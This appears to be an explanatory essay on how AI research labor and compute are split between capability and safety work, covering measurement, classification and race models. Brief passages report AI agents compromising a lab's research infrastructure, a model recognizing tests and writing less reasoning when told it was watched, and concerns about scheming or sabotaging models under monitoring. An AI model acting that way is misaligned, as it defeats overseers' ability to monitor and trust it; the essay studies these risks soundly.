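# How to direct AI systems' research work toward alignment and governance questions

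## What it means to put AI systems to work on safety and governance research

Companies that build advanced AI systems now use them for part of their own research. AI agents (programs in which a language model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor) write the software for experiments, start the experiments, monitor them for faults and help people interpret the results. Most of that effort goes into making the next system more capable. A smaller share goes into making AI systems safe and working out how people can keep control of AI development. Some of the people who argue for increasing that share work at these companies.

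AI labor is research work that AI systems do. Its supply depends on how capable the available models are and how much compute (the processing capacity of AI chips) a company gives them to run on. Capability research makes AI systems more capable, either by training stronger models or by finding better methods. Safety research makes them less likely to cause serious harm. Alignment research is the part of safety research concerned with the goals of AI systems, such as whether a model pursues the task its developer set or some other goal it picked up in training. Governance research deals with the laws, institutions, agreements and verification methods people use to control AI development, such as a technique for checking that a foreign data center complies with a treaty.

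Automated AI R&D means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces the next AI systems. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) define AI R&D as work that improves the capabilities of AI systems in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop. But Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, includes safety work in its AI R&D total. A figure for how much of a company's R&D its models perform therefore doesn't show whether the work was for capabilities or safety.

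### How much research AI systems do now

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates research work on a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. At AL0, the bottom of the scale, AI takes no part. At AL3 it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, labeled "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt, though a person still sets the task and supervises. At AL5 it works with no person involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the collaborating or leading level, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic made the ratings itself, from Slack messages and other internal records.

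In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI again relied on its own measurements, and over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Agent hours are also only a rough guide to output. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their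 session time waiting for a person to respond.

The main outside evidence on whether AI assistance speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

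Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions by saying the details could show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Some speed-up seems likely, but outsiders have little means of confirming its size.

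People still choose what to research. Toner and colleagues separate the typical tasks of a research engineer, such as writing code, fixing bugs and monitoring experiments, from those of a research scientist, such as forming hypotheses, ranking ideas and allocating compute. They saw AI systems providing the most value in engineering, especially coding. OpenAI found that its agents' work grew in every category of research between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of what the agents wrote.

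### Compute as the currency, and who spends it

A company has to find and hire more human researchers, but it can add AI labor by running more copies of a model it already has, which mainly requires chips. Those chips have three main uses: running finished models for paying customers (external inference), capability research, and safety research. Chip time used for one is unavailable for the others. A research project needs compute both to run the agents and to run the experiments they start.

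On August 7, 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the reinforcement-learning workloads (training by trial and reward) that OpenAI analyzed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. Allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These figures cover one kind of workload and are broken down by model, so they don't show how much of the displaced compute went to safety. They do suggest that restricting one use of chips will not by itself move them to safety research, and that someone has to assign them there.

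People at several levels make that assignment. Executives decide how much compute serves customers and how large the next training run will be. Team leads divide what their teams receive. Individual researchers then decide what their agents work on, and those decisions now involve substantial sums. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI by agent usage was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Outside the companies, funders affect how much AI labor independent researchers can afford, and regulators can attach conditions to what companies do. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on the subject in a personal capacity, sees an especially important role for companies and governments because they can direct large amounts of compute.

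### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith's essays also describe two feedback loops that help explain the purpose of this work. In the AI capabilities feedback loop, more capable AI systems do research that produces still more capable systems, which then continue the research. In the AI safety feedback loop, safe access to more capable systems improves people's ability to handle the systems that come after. For example, agents might build better tests for dangerous behavior, and a company could use those tests to decide how far to trust its next model with harder safety work. Only the safety loop is defined as requiring safe access. This requirement matters because safety research from a model that is working against its supervisors may be worse than none, whereas a developer can make a model more capable without being able to vouch for its motives.

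In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith worries that AI labor could massively accelerate capability research while safety research still depends on humans, who are scarce and slow by comparison and would run out of time. He allows that the safety problem might need only a small amount of human work, or that developers might exercise a great deal of restraint, but he would not rely on either. His preferred milestone is an AI system that safely does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Building one should be no harder than directly building a safe superintelligence (an AI far more able than people), and researchers who had one could do the remaining work much faster.

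The safety loop includes more than safety research in the narrow sense. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a simple model in which each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful system it has built, and a safety range, the most powerful system it could build and use safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the safety range, and three "security factors" determine whether a society succeeds.

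- Safety progress widens the range. It includes better control over what AI systems are motivated to do, and restrictions on what they could do if they misbehaved.
- Risk evaluation tracks where the frontier and the range lie and forecasts where further development will put them. Tests for dangerous capabilities belong here, as do safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system or training run is safe enough to go ahead.
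- Capability restraint steers or pauses development that would otherwise leave the range. A single company's caution counts, and so do mutual commitments that the parties can verify and rules that governments enforce.

Most governance research supports restraint, and some supports risk evaluation. AI labor could help by drafting agreements or designing ways to monitor them. Carlsmith is less sure how much it would help with a global pause. If governments could already impose one and lack only the political will, he notes, it is unclear how much AI labor alone would change. The framework also has to cover more than one developer, because a careful company does not make its rivals careful. It can, however, publish safety methods and tests that widen the range of capabilities everyone can develop safely.

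Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" for this work, a range of capability in which AI systems are able enough to be radically useful for safety but could not take over the world given the countermeasures in place. He considers it an especially important place to slow down, since every extra month there allows more safety work by systems that people can still contain. The upper edge depends partly on the countermeasures, so good safety work can raise it. Nobody has measured either edge precisely. Agents already complete multi-day tasks under supervision, which suggests that developers are close to the lower edge or have crossed it. Containment is already imperfect. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company could still shut the service down, which is some evidence that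 AI systems have not yet reached the upper edge.

### Moving labor from one loop to the other

In one safety project, Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap, after two human researchers had closed about 23% of it, according to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The agents used 800 compute-hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

The same agents could have spent those hours raising scores on a capability benchmark, using much the same skills. The essay *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* notes that many alignment tasks resemble ordinary machine-learning engineering because they require people or agents to write and debug complex code, use compute and get good training data. Moving labor to safety research therefore doesn't require a new kind of worker, but someone has to choose a safety problem, state it so that agents can tell whether they are making progress,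 allot chips for the agents and their experiments, and give up the other work those chips would have done.

The $18,000 cost in this case was modest. At the rates OpenAI reported, it equals about thirty days of agent use by its median researcher, or less than three days at the 90th percentile. This example is a poor guide to the cost of safety research in general, because a gap that can be expressed as a percentage is unusually well suited to automation. Carlsmith contrasts conceptual research, where people must rely almost entirely on thinking the matter through, with work where the main question is whether a number improved. Much capability research is of the numerical kind. Alignment research includes a good deal of ordinary experimental science and some conceptual work, which is harder to delegate to AI systems.

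### Safety plans that already count on AI labor

Leading companies already expect AI systems to do much of this work. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly in the hope of solving alignment, and says such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". It concedes that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI systems that improve themselves without human help. *The Checklist*, a safety plan organized around Anthropic's scale of risk levels, assumes that adequate safeguards for the most dangerous systems will probably require a surge of "AI-accelerated safety R&D" first.

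People disagree about how much AI labor to commit, when to commit it and how to check the results. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that checking will not be easy, even with agents that are not secretly working against their supervisors. On timing, Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that automation does not remove the need to slow down, because AI systems that do most of the alignment work still need time to do it. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. On the amount of labor, Carlsmith writes that automating alignment research could fail for lack of compute, money and staff even after someone has built a safe and expert AI researcher, and he admits he has no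 sophisticated answer beyond making the investment.

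## Measuring how much AI research work goes to safety now

In the week of July 13–20, 2026, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety work, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports a share of about 12% for R&D driven by AI systems. Anthropic measured its own compute use with its own categories, and it calls both estimates conservative.

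Press accounts disagree about what the 12% figure measures. Business Today, Mint and Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) give it as safety's share of AI-driven research compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as AI-driven work's share of all R&D compute, which would measure automation rather than safety. The first reading is more likely, because Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that between 6% and 12% of computing resources went to safety "depending on the type of research", which fits only if both numbers are safety shares.

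On that reading, safety's share of AI-driven compute (12%) was twice its share of overall R&D compute (6%). One possible reason is that large training runs use many chips without an agent directing them, which would lower only the overall share. Infobae also reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model.

### How much safety research AI systems do

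Neither percentage shows how much of Anthropic's total R&D compute goes to safety research run by AI systems. Calculating that also requires the share of R&D compute that AI systems drive, which the accounts that give 12% as safety's share of AI-driven compute do not report.

The following arithmetic is not Anthropic's. Let *a* be the missing figure, the share of R&D compute that AI systems drive. AI-run safety research then uses 0.12 × *a* of R&D compute, which is 1.2% if *a* is 10% and 3% if *a* is 25%. *a* can't be much above 50%, because at that point AI-run safety research would use the entire 6% of R&D compute that goes to safety. Anthropic's finding that Claude leads 26% of its R&D work can't be used as the value of *a*, because it covers tasks in August, while *a* is a share of compute in July.

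On EconoTimes' reading, safety would take 6% of R&D compute and AI-driven work 12%, but the overlap is unknown. If AI-driven compute were split between safety and capability research in the same way as the rest, AI-run safety research would take 0.06 × 0.12, or about 0.7% of R&D compute. The share could range from zero, if AI systems drove none of the safety work, to 6%, if they drove all of it. On either reading, then, the published figures are compatible with almost no AI-run safety research or with as much as 6%.

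A company could show how much of its AI research work goes to safety by publishing its compute for safety research and for capability research, each divided into AI-driven and human-driven work. It would also have to define "AI-driven". An agent may use a few dollars of compute to write a script, then launch an experiment that costs thousands. Counting only the agent's own compute would give a much smaller total than including the experiment's.

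A single week is also a short sample, and the result could depend on whether a large training run was under way. Mint reports that Anthropic plans to publish these metrics regularly, which would show how much the shares vary over time.

### Shares of R&D and shares of everything

The 6% is a share of R&D compute, so it leaves out the chips that serve paying customers. Anthropic describes its total compute in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission by late October (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The prospectus calls this compute "a single, fungible pool" that the company directs among research, model development, customers and internal use (quoted in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The passages Gan quotes don't give a percentage for each use, but they suggest that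 Anthropic could reassign chips to safety.

Gan, an economist, also cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If R&D took exactly 73% of a company's compute and safety took 6% of that, safety's share of all compute would be about 4.4%. The gap between the two percentages is larger in Gan's own model, which starts from an assumed split of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Safety is then 5% of all compute but 9% of R&D compute, and a company that wanted to look good could report the higher figure.

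Compute in Gan's scenario doubles every six months, so a company that kept 5% of its compute on safety would double its safety compute in that time. The share is a better guide to the company's priorities, but the amount determines how many agents and experiments its safety researchers can run.

### The GovAI metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organization GovAI, proposes fourteen metrics for tracking automation and its effects. Five are relevant to where research effort goes.

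| Metric | What it records | Who could collect it | How it could mislead about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute usage | Compute used at each stage of R&D, for internal inference and for customers | Companies; outsiders could make rough estimates from spending | A stage of work, such as experimentation, does not reveal its purpose |
| Researcher headcount | Number and seniority of researchers by team, and the spread of their performance | Companies, from personnel records; outsiders in part, from sites such as LinkedIn | It leaves out agents, and a team's name may not match its work |
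| Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of all R&D spending | Companies, from their accounts | It rises with chip prices and larger training runs, whatever happens to safety |
| Researcher time | Hours spent on activities such as coding, designing experiments and reviewing AI output | Companies, with tracking software that third parties could build | Time is a poor guide to output, and software misses thinking done away from a screen |
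| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their tasks | Companies, or outside survey organizations | The answers are subjective, and a speed-up is not an allocation |

The distribution of compute is the metric that comes closest to what is needed, but its proposed categories don't include safety. They are pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. Experiments on detecting deception and on faster training methods would both fall under experimentation, so a company could report this metric in full without disclosing the share that goes to safety.

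Chan and colleagues suggest a tool that could fill the gap. One classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) would label jobs as researchers submit them to a computing cluster, and another would label the logs of agents and chats. If each label also recorded the purpose of the work, a company could add up its safety compute directly. They rate the metric as moderately to highly feasible because companies probably already track compute closely to manage costs. But they consider the data highly sensitive, since it would show competitors how much compute a company has and how productively the company uses it. They therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry totals. Totals would protect each company's secrets but hide which companies devote little compute to safety.

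Anthropic has already done something similar to build its automation index. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company drew about 15,000 R&D tasks from its July records and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Anthropic could also have a model label each task by whether its purpose was safety. The company would then be relying on its own product to judge its own conduct, so people would need to check a sample of the labels. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

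Surveys and time records are more useful for showing what a given amount of compute achieves. The staff survey can compare speed-ups across teams, such as a safety team and a pre-training team. If agents tripled the pre-training team's output but raised the safety team's by only 50%, safety research would fall behind even if its share of compute stayed the same.

All five metrics are hard to verify because they rely heavily on company records. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Companies would instead be tempted to overstate safety shares. Chan and colleagues recommend that independent organizations corroborate the numbers or collect the data themselves under standard protocols. Anthropic says it will embed evaluators from several outside organizations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment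 teams, and have them monitor metrics such as its compute shares. METR's earlier, separate review shows that such access is possible. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers (ETV Bharat). To check a safety share, evaluators would also need job records and permission to publish their findings.

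### Compute, staff, spending and papers

Safety's share of research can be measured in compute, staff or spending, and the choice can change the result a good deal. In an invented example, a company spends 80% of its R&D budget on compute and 20% on staff, and safety gets 6% of the compute and 15% of the staff costs. Safety then gets 7.8% of total R&D spending, and the company could truthfully report its share as 6%, 7.8% or 15%. Chan and colleagues explain how to count researchers and R&D spending but give no current counts of safety staff or safety budgets, so there is no such figure to compare with Anthropic's 6%.

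Measuring by compute probably undercounts safety research that depends on people. Anthropic itself notes that some safety work relies more on human expertise than on chips. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the automated safety project described earlier cost about $18,000, with nine agents working in parallel and sharing findings through a common forum. A hundred projects of that size would cost about $1.8 million. A company could therefore add a lot of useful safety research while barely changing the share of its compute that goes to safety.

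Headcount has the opposite weakness, because it counts the people who choose problems and check results but misses the AI labor they direct. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A staff count would not distinguish ten safety researchers with a thousand agents from ten with none.

Published papers are the easiest unit for outsiders to use because counting them doesn't require a company's permission. However, the company decides what to publish, and a paper may represent a week of work or a year. Agents also make papers easier to produce, so the number could rise faster than knowledge. Chan and colleagues don't include a count of papers among their fourteen metrics.

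Compute sorted by purpose is the best of these units for measuring how much AI labor goes to safety, provided it covers both the agents and their experiments. Headcount is also useful because people still have to direct and check the work.

### What counts as safety research

All of these measures depend on someone deciding which work is safety research. Descriptions of Anthropic's 6% vary. Infobae gives alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations as examples of the work counted. Ghaffary calls it "safety monitoring", which is a different and much narrower activity.

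The measured share of AI research work that goes to safety can depend heavily on whether monitoring is included. At Anthropic, one system checks agents' actions before they take effect. It analyzed more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another reviews completed work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about 50 of which reach a human reviewer. This monitoring makes the agents safer to use, but it mostly consists of running existing tools. The compute it uses also grows with the number of agents. If a company counted monitoring as safety research and then doubled the number of agents doing capability research, its reported safety compute would rise even if it started no new safety projects.

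Other work has both a safety purpose and a commercial one. Product safeguards, such as filters that stop a chatbot from helping to make weapons, prevent serious harm, and a company may need them before it can sell the product. Security keeps criminals from stealing a dangerous model, which is also one of the company's most valuable assets. Obedience may be the hardest to classify, because a model that reliably follows instructions is usually safer, and customers also pay for that reliability.

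Safety research can also advance capabilities, an effect called capability spillover. Gan points out that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, but that separating safety research from capability research is harder. Both kinds of research use the same chips and often much of the same code. One proposed workaround is to count only the research that a company publishes.

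### A procedure for classifying projects

A company or an outside evaluator could ask four questions about each project. Classifying projects is better than classifying whole teams, because a safety team may also do product work.

1. Does the project produce new knowledge, a new method or a new test? If it only runs an existing safeguard, record it as safety operations.
2. Which serious harm would the result make less likely, and what would count as success? The team should write this down before it starts. If the only measure of success is a general benchmark score or a sales figure, the project is capability or product work.
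3. Would the company pay for the project, at this size, if it cared only about performance and revenue? If it would not, record the project as safety research. If it would, or if nobody can tell, record it as mixed.
4. Has anyone started using the result for something else? If so, classify the compute for that new use separately.

The company would then report a narrow figure for safety research alone, a broad figure that adds mixed projects, and a separate figure for safety operations. The people answering the third question must use judgment and have an interest in the answer, so an evaluator should reclassify a random sample of projects without seeing the company's labels and publish how often the two sets of labels agreed.

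Running a monitor on research agents' activity each day is safety operations. Developing a way to catch harmful behavior that builds up slowly across several agents is new research aimed at a clear harm. A company that depends on agents might pay for some of this research anyway to avoid costly mistakes, so whether to label it "safety research" or "mixed" depends on the third question. A project that looks for deliberate sabotage so rare that it hardly affects output is better labeled "safety research".

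A company would fund most work on training models to follow instructions just to satisfy its customers. Such a project is mixed if the team can name a serious harm that the training should prevent, and product work if its only goal is customer satisfaction. A separate study of whether the model still follows instructions when its input suggests that nobody is monitoring it would usually count as safety research, because customers may never notice that kind of failure.

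Chan and colleagues recommend testing how well models do AI research, as an early sign of how far AI systems could automate R&D. A company that builds such a test to decide whether a new model needs tighter controls is doing safety research. If it would have built the same test anyway to guide training, the project is mixed. If a training team later uses the score as a target for making models better at research, the compute for that training counts as capability research. The test's code may be identical in both uses, so a classifier given only the code couldn't distinguish them.

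These records would also help expose relabeling. Suppose a company uses 100 units of R&D compute, including 6 for safety research and 4 for monitoring, which it files under infrastructure. It then moves monitoring into the safety category and announces that safety's share has risen to 10%. The same jobs continue with the same owners and the same measures of success, but 4 units that were counted as infrastructure are now counted as safety. A real increase of 4 units would show up as new safety projects, with less compute left for other R&D unless the total had grown. The simplest check is to recalculate an earlier week under the new definition, because if relabeling explains the rise, safety's share for that week will also be 10%.

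This check would miss a slower kind of relabeling. If safety projects got chips more easily, researchers would have a reason to describe capability projects in safety terms from the start, without anyone changing a definition. To detect this, evaluators would have to examine the projects themselves, looking for measures of success that had drifted toward general benchmarks and a growing gap between the company's labels and the evaluators' own.

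## Why capability research gets most of the AI labor

An AI company that assigns a thousand more agents to safety research must use its own chips, which could have served customers or trained its next model, while much of the benefit goes to rival companies and the public. Capability research brings in revenue that the company keeps, helps it stay level with rivals, and often produces results that a computer can score. These differences explain much of why safety received only about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in the week it measured. Some are stronger than others, and some may weaken as AI systems take over more of the research.

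### Who pays and who benefits

Customers pay more for a stronger model, and the company that trained it keeps the money. Safety research is closer to a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it. If one company finds a reliable way to detect deception in models and publishes it, every other company can use the method. If the method prevents a catastrophe, it also benefits people who have never bought an AI product. A company that counts only its own gains will therefore do less safety research than the public would want, and governance research has even fewer buyers.

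Reducing AI risk could be worth far more to the public than to a private company. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even with no weight on future generations. Suppose the people of a country of 300 million each face a 1% risk of death, and a company worth $1 trillion faces a 1% risk of losing all its value. At Jones's value, the population would pay up to $30 trillion to remove the risk. The company, counting only its own expected loss, would pay up to $10 billion, or one three-thousandth as much.

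Safety researchers also compete with customers for chips. According to Anthropic's prospectus, which Gan cites, demand for compute has historically exceeded capacity, so a chip used for safety research could probably have earned money instead. But the same is true of capability research, which gets far more chips, so current revenue can't fully explain the difference. Companies seem to spend this much on capability research to gain a lead in a later market, and they can lose that lead to a rival.

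### The race between companies

A small table with invented numbers shows how two companies can each neglect safety research that both would like to see done. A company that devotes a larger share of its research to safety loses 3 units through lower sales and slower progress. The extra research saves each company 2 units because it reduces a risk they share.

| | Company B keeps its safety share | Company B raises its safety share |
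|---|---|---|
| Company A keeps its safety share | A: 0, B: 0 | A: +2, B: −1 |
| Company A raises its safety share | A: −1, B: +2 | A: +1, B: +1 |

If company A moves alone, it gives up 3 and gets back 2, so it ends up at −1. If company B has already moved, A still does better by staying put, which leaves it at +2 instead of +1. B is in the same position, so both stay at 0, although both would be at +1 if they moved together. With a third company, moving together would leave each at +3, but moving alone would still leave a company at −1.

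The result depends on the payoffs. If customers rewarded a company's own safety research with an extra 1.5 units, a company that moved alone would gain 0.5 units, so both would move.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early formal model of the race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

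Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. Teams choose the safety level at which the gain and loss balance, *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the probability of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity between them reduces that probability to zero, while increasing the number of teams to five, with enmity still at 1, raises it to 80%.

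In this model, each team chooses its level of safety once, and the only drawback of more safety is a lower chance of winning. Safety means the precautions a team takes with its own AI, so no team can use another's safety research. Racing therefore reduces safety in the model even without the public-good problem.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that split a limited budget between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation, in an article from her university (UChicago Harris, 2026), is that a catastrophe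 would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

This model depends on two assumptions: that being first is enormously valuable, and that a firm cannot use the same resources for both speed and safety. The second assumption holds well for chips. It holds less well for people who can direct and check safety research, because a company that is short of them can't hire more just by slowing its next training run.

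Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a month's delay must reduce the accumulated risk of catastrophe before a company will accept it. Three companies acting under a common rule would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%, while a company racing two rivals would require 8.3%. Of that 8.3%, 0.25 points come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from ignoring the harm to its rivals, and 7.5 from the contest for commercial leadership.

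The contest's share of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule is partly built in, because Gan sets the contest's strength so that racing companies will put half their compute into capability research. The contest's share also depends on how dangerous AI development is. It averages about 65% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that probability is 25%. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%, so his results explain why companies move fast better than they explain why safety gets so little.

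All three models leave out a company's chance to respond to what its rival does. If the companies in the table faced the same choice every month, one that abandoned joint restraint would gain 1 unit immediately, then lose 1 unit every month after its rival followed. Neither company gains by abandoning restraint if each values next month at least half as much as the current month. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a fuller version in which two firms can change speed at any time. Only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, both racing and mutual restraint are stable at intermediate levels, and only restraint is stable when the risk is high.

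Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. Armstrong and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, their probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. Their teams can use this knowledge only to judge how much safety to give up, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to respond to a rival. Real companies can respond, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is a better guide on this point, but it is a weaker guide to safety research because safety in it advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms spend. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the same simplification in a race between two identical players.

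Some evidence from companies fits the race explanation. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points to OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, which allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Company leaders have also asked for collective restraint. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for slowing frontier AI development, and Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several rivals soon supported him. Companies caught in a race like the one in the table would likely make such requests while continuing to race, although a company might also make them for show.

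### Scores that a computer can assign

A capability project often has a score that a program can compute, such as the share of coding problems a model solves or the cost of training it to a given level of performance. Developers can train models directly against the score by rewarding whatever raises it. Agents can work on the problem overnight, keeping the changes that help and discarding the rest, and in the morning a manager can see how much the score improved for the compute used.

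Many alignment questions have no such score. An example is whether a model behaves well because it has good aims or because it is waiting until it has enough power to take over. The direct test would be to give it that power, which nobody should do, so researchers have to use indirect tests and judge what the results mean.

Rodriguez describes how such tests can mislead. About half the time, OpenAI's Astra model could tell that it was being tested, so its good behavior in the tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less down. Training models to score well on these tests might make them better at recognizing tests. Capability scores have the same problem, but customers will eventually notice if a coding model can't code.

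In a discussion of Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research, a reader argued that capability research ultimately faces objective checks such as revenue, while people have to evaluate alignment with judgment that may be faulty. The reader added that developers can recover from a failed capability project and try again, which might be impossible after a severe alignment failure. Carlsmith broadly agreed, and thinks it "very possible" that capability research is inherently easier to automate.

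Another reader pointed out that when an AI reviewer names an idea missing from a safety paper, a person can usually check whether it is missing, but has no similar check when the reviewer reports that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that developers face much the same difficulty when they ask an AI system for a better model design, as long as the system isn't deliberately withholding ideas. When people can't judge research directly, they can examine the process that produced it, including how developers built the AI that did the work. Carlsmith expects most evaluations to combine direct judgment of the research with examination of the process.

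Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about empirical alignment research, which he compares with biology and physics. People have a decent record of evaluating work in those fields, and companies have commercial reasons to make AI systems good at such work. He worries more about alignment questions that resemble philosophy or long-range forecasting. The lack of scores therefore explains the neglect of conceptual work better than the neglect of experiments. The Anthropic project in which agents closed 97% of a performance gap had a score from the start, but projects like it still have to compete with capability research for chips.

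### Which research will speed up first

Jan Wehner has built a simple model of which areas of AI research will be the first to become ten times faster through automation. He compares five safety areas with five capability areas. If capability research speeds up years earlier, dangerous systems could arrive before AI labor has done much to make them safe.

Wehner rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher number means the factor makes a speed-up easier. He based his ratings on a sample of papers and on AI-written reports about daily work in each field. He then combined them with ratings from three AI models, giving his own more weight. The table averages his published ratings over the five areas on each side.

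| Factor | Weight | Safety areas | Capability areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labor more than by compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Relies on engineering more than on new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by scheming AI systems | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
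| Papers and code to learn from | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |

Safety research averages 5.21 overall and capability research 6.45. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent, scores highest at 7.35, and alignment theory scores lowest at 4.04. The two sides overlap. Methods for pre-training, the long first stage of training a language model, score only 5.37 because they need so much compute, while tests for dangerous capabilities score 5.93.

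The two most heavily weighted factors nearly cancel out, since capability research has much clearer feedback but safety research gains more from extra labor. Most of the remaining gap comes from capability's greater reliance on engineering, the risk of sabotage and commercial incentives. Recalculating the averages shows that the weight on labor would have to more than double, to about 5.4, before the two sides scored equally. Dropping commercial incentives, which companies partly control, still leaves capability ahead by about 1.0. Wehner's result therefore doesn't depend on a single weight, although all the ratings behind it are judgments.

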